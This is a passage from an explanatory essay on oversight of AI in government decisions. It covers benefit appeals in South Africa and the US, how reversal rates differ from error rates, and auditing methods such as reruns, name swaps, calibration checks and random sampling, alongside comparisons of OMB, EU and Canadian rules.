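The French regulator, which worked on the investigation, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process" (CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026)). Uber disputes this, saying that a human was always involved in permanent deactivations, that drivers could appeal, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). If the Dutch courts accept that a human took part, they will have to decide how much that person had to do. Otherwise, the case will leave open the harder question of whether token review is enough.

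Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about what reviewers need. Companies that build high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. But in Qazi's experiment, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed bad advice, so awareness alone is unlikely to be enough.

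Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Commission's proposal would delay it until as late as December 2, 2027.

Ben Green is skeptical of all such requirements. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people usually cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He thinks the policies can make matters worse by letting governments adopt flawed systems and then blame the official who failed to catch the flaw. He wants agencies to show that a system is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before they use it. India's draft rules carry the risk he describes because they make the judge solely responsible for a decision that used AI.

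### An appeal that uses the same data

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to about eight million people with almost no income. People apply online, and a computer checks government databases and their bank accounts. Until a court intervened, the rules barred people from submitting new evidence when they appealed.

The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the bank check counted any deposit as income, even a loan or money the person was holding for someone else. Suppose a woman's cousin sends her 700 rand toward a funeral. The income limit is 624 rand, so the computer refuses her. If the appeal repeats the check, it will find the same 700 rand and refuse her again. The bank's record is accurate, but the check is wrong to treat the money as income.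 Under the old rules, she could not explain this in her appeal.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the rules unconstitutional. The government conceded that appeals did not allow further evidence. The judge wrote that people needed "a complete rehearing of and fresh determination on the merits" (Twala, 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*). His ruling required the government to accept new information on appeal, according to the law firm Fasken (2025).

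The fall in approvals cited in the judgment does not show that the computer refused a larger share of applicants. After the government tightened the rules in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, but applications also fell, from more than 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, so the approval rate stayed at about 69%. Many people may have stopped applying because they could apply only online, or because the government had lowered the income limit from 595 rand to 350 at the same time.

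The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. The government's lawyer argued that people receive reasons for a refusal and can correct the relevant database before the appeal tribunal checks the databases again. He also said officials could never process 15 million people a month by hand. The applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, replied that people file a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them, and that some sources suggest the databases wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

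Correcting a database helps someone whom a former employer still lists as staff, but not the woman with the funeral money, because her bank record contains no mistake. People seeking a correction also have to go to whichever agency holds the wrong record, and that agency may have no deadline for fixing it.

The tribunal's 99% refusal rate does not prove that appeals are useless, because most people who appeal might be ineligible. But even if only one in ten were eligible, at least 90% of the eligible people would lose, since only 1% of all appeals succeed. The refusal rate is reassuring only if almost nobody who appeals is eligible, which is hard to believe when both sides reportedly accept that the system's databases are unreliable.

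Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the appeal court reserved judgment and had not ruled by November 25. The government has put its plan for a permanent basic income grant on hold until the court rules.

### Who appeals

Appeals in American health insurance have almost the opposite result. In 2023, people appealed only 11.7% of the treatment requests that private Medicare plans refused, but the plans fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered, according to the research organization KFF. As with the reversal rates in *Mathews*, neither the 81.7% nor South Africa's 1% is an error rate.

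A lawsuit in Minnesota shows how easily people confuse reversal rates with error rates. It accuses the insurer UnitedHealth of using an AI model with a 90% error rate to cut off elderly patients' care. The complaint bases that figure on how often patients won their appeals, and alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The Volokh Conspiracy repeats the figure as an allegation and adds that there seems to be no independent research on the model. UnitedHealth denies that the model makes coverage decisions. If the allegations are true, appeals worked well for the few who used them, but the reversal rate does not show how often the model was wrong about everyone else.

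Steven Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) explains why appeals can work well even when few people use them. People often know whether a decision about them is wrong. If appealing takes some money or effort and the reviewer can usually recognize an error, people with good cases will appeal and most others will not, so reviewers will spend their time mainly on decisions that are likely to be wrong.

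When people cannot tell whether a decision is wrong, appeals can add errors. In an invented example, an accurate AI system refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Human reviewers decide 80% of appeals correctly, whether the refusal was right or wrong.

| | Appeals unrelated to merit | Wrongly refused people appeal more often |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals appealed | 5 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Right refusals appealed | 95 of 950 | 50 of 950 |
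| Wrong refusals corrected | 4 | 24 |
| Right refusals reversed by mistake | 19 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions after appeals | 65 | 36 |

Human review increases the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 65 in the first column, but the same reviewers reduce it to 36 in the second. With these reviewers, appeals reduce errors only if more than 20% of the people who appeal were wrongly refused. That share becomes harder to reach as the first decision-maker becomes more accurate, so this objection to human appeals will grow stronger as AI improves.

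It is still not a good reason to abolish appeals. The table gives an undeserved benefit the same weight as a wrongful refusal, but only the refusal deprives someone of something, and due process exists mainly to prevent that. The objection is stronger in a dispute between two people, such as a custody case, where any mistake on appeal harms one of them. An agency can also move from the first column to the second by sending better notices. Kimber Taylor did not know she had a strong case, because Florida had told her only that she earned too much.

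Even a successful appeal corrects only one case. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police arrested a man because a database still listed a warrant that a court had withdrawn months earlier. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence from his arrest to be used, partly because he had not shown that such errors were systemic. Someone with a single wrong record has little chance of showing that. A reviewer who overturns an AI decision because of a faulty rule should therefore be able to require the agency to look for everyone else the rule affected.

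### When review catches unfamiliar errors

An LLM's worst errors may come without the usual warning signs, so a reviewer needs information from a source other than the LLM, such as the original file, a new document, or a conversation with the person affected.

It also helps if reviewers decide before seeing the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think first, in an experiment with 199 participants. People followed wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. They still followed it sometimes, and they liked the most effective methods least. An agency under pressure to save time would be tempted to drop those methods.

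To catch omissions, the reviewer needs a list of what the decision should cover. A Medicaid reviewer who reads "income too high" may see nothing wrong, but one who had to check first whether anyone in the household was a child or had recently given birth would have found the rule that protected Taylor and her son. A list covers only the exceptions its writers thought of, so someone should also be free to ask other questions.

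An independent second decision will often differ from the AI system's, and somebody then has to choose between them. In the earlier example, an official and an AI system are each right in 80 of 100 cases, with a kappa of 0.19. They disagree in 26 cases, and each is right in 13 of those. If the official always prevails, the agency corrects 13 of the AI's errors but introduces 13 new ones, so the total number of errors stays the same. The agency benefits only if it examines those 26 cases more closely, with more evidence or a hearing. In another seven cases, the official and the AI are both wrong, and nobody will have a reason to look again unless the person affected appeals.

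## Testing, monitoring and limits on use

An agency that decides cases by machine can look for errors without waiting for appeals. It can rerun a case, change one detail to see whether the decision changes, or search for all other cases with the same facts. Few of these checks would work on a human judge. Each check catches some kinds of error but is nearly useless for finding others.

### Rerunning a case

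The simplest check is to see whether the decision changes when nothing else does. The agency:

1. saves everything the system received, including its standing instructions;
2. runs the same input again several times, with no record of the earlier answers;
3. sends the case to an official if any answer differs.

More runs make the check more likely to reveal a disagreement. If an LLM approves a borderline claim 80% of the time and refuses it 20% of the time, two runs will disagree only 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Five runs will include a disagreement 67% of the time, and 20 runs about 99% of the time. The check fails if software makes answers perfectly repeatable, because every run gives the same result however close the case was. An agency that uses such software could instead shuffle the order of the documents between runs.

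Reruns expose decisions that depend on chance, but not mistakes that a model makes every time. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two models that can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Each model answered 1,171 problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge eight times in each mode. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised that rate in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of problems), typically by 13 percentage points. On graduate-level science questions, the larger model's wrong answers matched 61% of the time without reasoning and 74% with it.

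Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which they got fewer than half of their answers right fell from 37% to 14% on average. But rerunning a model that reasons is less likely to reveal its remaining mistakes. These models were fairly small and none of the problems were legal, so the effect in a benefits office could be larger or smaller.

Asking a model to check its own decision is not a reliable safeguard. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produce something with a particular property and then judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves most also tended to repeat more physician-confirmed medical mistakes. A correlation across ten models does not prove that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a good reason against choosing a model because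 it approves its own work.

### Changing one irrelevant detail

Someone who suspects that a judge disliked their name can hardly ever prove it. An agency can test a machine for this bias by running two copies of the same file that differ only in the name. It can do the same with the person's sex or the tone of their letter.

Some decisions will change by chance when files are run again, so the agency also needs to rerun the original files for comparison. It should compare the direction of the changes as well as their number. Suppose, with invented figures, that swapping the surnames in 1,000 files changes 40 decisions, and rerunning the original files also changes 40. Chance should produce about as many changes from approval to refusal as from refusal to approval. If 35 of the 40 changes after the swap were from approval to refusal, the new surnames were hurting people, even though the totals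 match.

Warren McCleskey relied on a statewide study, which could not prove bias in his own case. An agency can run a test like this on one person's file, which comes much closer to such proof, although a court might still ask whether anyone intended the result.

The test covers only the details that somebody thinks to change. A file without the person's name still contains their neighborhood and clinic, which may give the model much the same information. The test also misses any mistake that appears in both versions. MiDAS would have passed, since it averaged everyone's wages the same way.

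### Sending uncertain cases to a person

An agency can let a machine decide the cases it can predict with high confidence and leave the rest to officials. This depends on calibration, which is how closely a system's probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a calibrated system gives each of 200 people a 70% chance of being eligible, about 140 of them will be. The hypothetical system below is perfectly calibrated.

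| Stated chance that the person is eligible | Claims | Eligible people |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 |

If the machine approved every claim above 50% and refused the rest, it would make 150 mistakes. Of those mistakes, 120 would be among the 400 claims in the middle two rows. If officials decided those 400 claims instead and got 85% right, they would make 60 mistakes, and the total would fall to 90.

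Confident mistakes still get through. Ten eligible people in the bottom row would lose without an official ever opening their files.

A system can also be calibrated on average but wrong about a particular group. Suppose 20 of the 200 people in the bottom row are new mothers like Kimber Taylor, and eight of them are eligible. The row still contains ten eligible people, as the system predicted, but 40% of the new mothers are eligible, not 5%. An agency should check calibration separately for groups with special rules. It should also check accuracy, because a system that gave all 1,000 people a 59% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the agency decide who should get the benefit.

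A confidence signal can reverse its meaning when a model changes how it answers. In the smaller of Althoubi's two models, a high probability for the final answer was associated with correct answers when the model answered directly, but with wrong answers when it reasoned first. An agency that tested the signal in one mode and then switched to the other could send officials the wrong cases for review.

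### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that courts can enforce, and thinks it would usually be the best way to address due process, privacy and discrimination. Huq would limit machine decisions according to what the technology can predict, and the right would apply within those limits. Huq concludes that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to a human decision: accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and wider harm to society.

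Insisting on human decisions can produce worse results. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, it went back to human decision-makers, who found defective pipes far less often.

But calibration describes performance across many cases, so a right to it would not protect every individual. Huq also retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing help because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into the result and found the mistake. Even if a well-calibrated check is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, someone like Taylor may be among the other 5%, and proof of good calibration would not help her. The right could add to notice and a hearing, but not replace them.

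Calibration is also hard to prove when later events cannot show whether a decision was right. For a disability claim, for example, reviewers have to establish the right answer by carefully deciding the case again, and they may disagree.

### Fixing the model version

Test results apply only to the version that the agency tested. Claude Opus 4.6 became noticeably better at one legal rule between March and April 2026 without a change of name, and another model could as easily get worse. An agency can guard against this in four steps:

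1. It requires the vendor to keep a numbered version unchanged.
2. It records the instructions, settings and software used with that version.
3. It runs a fixed set of test cases before accepting any update.
4. It keeps the old version available, so that someone who appeals can have their case rerun on the system that decided it.

This catches unannounced changes, but it does not stop a model from giving different answers to the same question. It also preserves the model's existing mistakes. An agency that had kept the March version of Opus 4.6 would have kept making worse decisions than necessary.

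The cases a model decides can change even if the model does not. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may do badly on claims about long COVID. Keeping the model version fixed must therefore be combined with monitoring.

### Auditing a random sample

Appeals can reveal errors only in the cases that people appeal. To check other cases too, an agency can draw decisions at random from its whole caseload and have officials decide them again from the original files, without seeing the machine's answers. A senior official then works out which answer was right in each disagreement.

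If 50 of 1,000 sampled decisions are wrong, the error rate is about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. A much smaller sample is enough to detect a very bad system. Michigan eventually reversed about 70% of the unappealed fraud findings it reviewed, so a random sample of 20 of those findings would have contained about 14 unsound ones.

Agencies can also audit human decisions, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did. Auditing a machine is more useful, because the agency can use one mistake in the sample to work out which other cases to search for.

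A random sample easily misses rare faults. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of the affected ones. Auditors also miss the machine's errors when they would make the same ones themselves, for example because the whole office has misread a rule.

Caputo would also audit the officials who review AI recommendations. If an official approves recommendations faster than anyone could read the files, or never overrides one, that is evidence that the official isn't really reviewing them. The Government of Canada's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments record human overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use those records to find and correct problems.

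### Why rare failures are hard to rule out

Rane's concern about wildly unpredictable behavior is partly about failures so rare that an ordinary test would not contain one. A test with no failures does put a limit on how common they are. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

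$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

At any higher rate, the test would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Cases tested without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

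An agency that wants to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, it needs about 47,000 in total.

The test cases must also resemble those the system will handle in use, and reruns do not count as new cases. For example, GPT-5's 200 correct runs in the car-accident experiment count as eight cases at most. Even eight unrelated cases without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 31%.

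Measuring failure rates for small groups requires even larger tests. If one claimant in 100 has a particular disability, a test of 30,000 ordinary claims will include about 300 people who have it. Even with no failures among those 300, the test would rule out only failure rates above 1% for that group.

At half an hour per case, finding the right answers for 30,000 cases would take one official more than seven years of full-time work. Officials also make mistakes far more often than once in 10,000 cases, so many apparent failures would be the officials' own errors. Some failures are much easier to detect, because an ordinary program can check whether a payment exceeds the legal maximum or whether a cited rule exists.

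Nobody tests human officials to this standard. An official who decides 1,000 cases a year would need 30 years to decide 30,000. Courts applying *Mathews* also consider only the generality of cases. But no single official decides every case in a national program, as one AI system could.

### Caputo's proposals

Caputo wants agencies to put their tests on record, where courts and claimants can use them. There are three proposals.

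**A dossier on each system.** Whenever an agency adopts an AI system for making rules or deciding cases, it would have to document:

- what the system does, whether a human reviews its output, and how often reviewers actually depart from it;
- where its data came from;
- how well it performs, including for different groups;
- how testers tried to make it fail, and what they found;
- how the agency will monitor it;
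- what explanations it can give, and how far to trust them;
- every change to the system, and who is responsible for it;
- what the vendor refuses to disclose.

Systems with higher stakes would need fuller documentation. This documentation would be part of the official record of the agency's action, so people could challenge a decision by showing that a test was inadequate or that the agency had ignored a known fault.

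**New procedure after a material change.** An update would be material if it significantly changed the results, the reasons behind them or the people affected. A new disability model might approve the same share of claims as before but give more weight to medical evidence than to work history. Claimants would need to know this so that they could send different evidence. The agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. If the update changed the standard applied in practice, the agency would have to follow the same procedure as for amending a rule.

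If deference depended on audits, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable when the agency had completed the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, but not just by claiming that AI is untrustworthy.

The dossier would have helped in Idaho, where the plaintiffs needed experts to uncover information the state should have written down. Michigan would have had to test MiDAS before using it, and even a modest test might have shown that averaging wages made honest claims look fraudulent.

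Deference is the riskier part because a person with one refusal letter and no expert would find it hard to identify a specific flaw, and the presumption makes that disadvantage harder to overcome. Caputo also asks agencies only to document what explanations are available, not to use systems that can give true ones. An agency could therefore pass every audit and still be unable to tell someone why they lost, so courts should not accept an audit in place of notice.

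It also matters who does the auditing. Caputo suggests using audit units inside each agency alongside inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and a central office for the most important systems. An auditor inside the agency may share its blind spots. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's long-standing power to protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president. This may make independent auditing within the executive branch harder to arrange. The Government Accountability Office is outside that branch because it works for Congress.

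### What US agencies must do now

Federal agencies already have to do some of this. OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. It presumes this for many uses that matter to due process, including benefits eligibility, bail, sentencing and asylum. For high-impact AI, an agency must:

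- test the system before using it;
- write an impact assessment and have it checked by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system;
- monitor it for harmful effects and changes in performance;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

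An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI. But its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The agency must renew each waiver every year and publish a summary of it. Small, temporary pilot programs are exempt if the officer certifies them, even when they affect real people.

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They labeled 445 of them high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risks. Some agencies may have done the tests without reporting them, but the people affected cannot tell whether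 they did.

The words "principal basis" let agencies exclude many uses of AI from the high-impact category. Agencies decided that 110 uses on the presumed list were not high-impact, often on the grounds that AI was not the principal basis for a decision, and some removed the label around the April 2026 compliance deadline, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to say whether AI is the principal basis for a decision when a human also takes part. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the process at all.

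The memo also excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so it might not cover a federal version of MiDAS or Robodebt at all. Both did more proven harm than any LLM has yet done in a benefits program. The memo binds only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to the state systems in Arkansas, Idaho and Michigan.

### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* addresses a question close to Friedler's. It covers systems that make or assist an administrative decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes systems that produce a summary or score for an officer to read before deciding. The Directive also covers systems that apply rules written by people, unless the system only does a calculation or applies a clear legal criterion such as a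 minimum age. Pilots are covered if they affect real clients.

Departments must assess each system before using it. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire gives up to 169 points for risk, based partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels. Under the directive's 2023 text, which the government amended in June 2025, a human had to make the final decision at levels III and IV, and a level IV system also needed the Treasury Board's approval.

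The tool can lower a system's risk score in two odd ways. First, it takes 15% off the score if a department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk. A system with 90 points would score 53% and fall in level III, but the deduction would lower it to 45%, which is level II. Under the 2023 text, that would have removed the requirement for a human to make the final decision. Second, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing about a risk can make a system look safer.

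| | Caputo's proposals | M-25-21 | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases | AI that is a principal basis for an important decision | Automated systems that make or assist a decision about a client |
| After a major change | Updated dossier and notice, sometimes a full rulemaking | Reassessment | Updated impact assessment |
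| Who checks | Internal and external auditors | Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI | Outside experts for riskier systems (2023 text) |
| If the agency fails to comply | Less deference in court | It must stop using the AI, unless it has a waiver | Penalties chosen by the Treasury Board |

Canada's directive has the widest scope, while M-25-21 has the toughest penalty, at least on paper. Only Caputo's plan would let someone who lost a benefit rely directly in court on an agency's failure to test its AI system.

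### Automating approvals but not refusals

Some errors are so hard to find that an agency may do better to restrict what the machine can decide. It could, for example, let the machine approve claims but never refuse them. Canada's immigration department has used roughly this design for routine visitor visas. Its software can find an applicant eligible, but officers make any refusals.

For example, if the calibrated system described earlier approves only the 400 claims in the top row, it makes 20 mistakes, all in the claimant's favor. Officials decide the other 600 claims. If they are right 85% of the time, they will wrongly refuse only one or two of the ten eligible people in the bottom row, where the system would have refused all ten. But they will also wrongly approve nearly 30 people in that row who do not qualify.

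This design suits due process because a mistaken approval takes nothing from the claimant at the time, though the agency may later discover the mistake and demand the money back. Fraudsters can also learn what triggers an automatic approval.

The other drawback is delay. If the office can decide 100 claims a week, adding the claims in the bottom row makes the last person wait six weeks instead of four. The people who wait will mostly be those with unusual circumstances. Officials may also become suspicious of every file they receive, since they know the machine did not approve it. Mixing in some claims that the machine would have approved, without identifying them, would reduce that suspicion but lengthen the queue.

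A court could treat bail similarly, by letting a system order a defendant's release but leaving detention to a judge. Mistaken releases would then harm the victims of any new crimes. The approach does not work in a custody dispute, because a decision for one parent is a decision against the other.

### Excluding decisions that involve discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. A separate section requires authorities that use automation to consider relevant facts that the person affected reports but the automated process would miss.

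The rule keeps machines away from decisions they handle badly, such as balancing a strict rule against what seems just in one case. It does little about errors in applying fixed rules, such as Robodebt's averaging, which was simple arithmetic. Even intent, which MiDAS could not determine, is a question of fact, not discretion. The duty to consider what people report might have helped the victims of both schemes more, if someone had read their replies.

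Excluding discretionary decisions from automation leaves them with officials, who take longer and may differ from one another as much as asylum judges do. It also gives governments a reason to replace discretion with rigid rules so that they can automate more. German social benefits fall under a separate code, which allows full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case.

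### Barring AI from irreversible decisions

A government could also keep AI out of decisions that nobody can undo, such as deporting someone to a country where they may be killed. Ordinary safeguards fail here because a successful appeal comes too late. Canada's levels take irreversibility into account without banning any use of AI, since the directive describes level IV decisions as often having irreversible effects.

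A ban on using AI for irreversible decisions would have to define "irreversible", which is difficult. Back pay could have restored George Eldridge's benefits, but his family had already lost their home. A ban limited to deportation and similar cases would not have protected him, while one that covered every serious loss would apply to much of the welfare system.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Someone who spends weeks in jail waiting for a judge cannot get that time back, and some people in India's court backlog will die before their cases are heard. If a machine could have decided correctly on the first day, a rule that makes them wait for a human has harmed them, even though no error will appear in the record.

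For benefits, an agency can reduce that harm by paying people until an official decides. *Goldberg* requires this for people already on welfare, and an agency could extend it to new applicants whom the machine finds likely to qualify. Some of the money will go to people who do not qualify, which is the cost Justice Black objected to.
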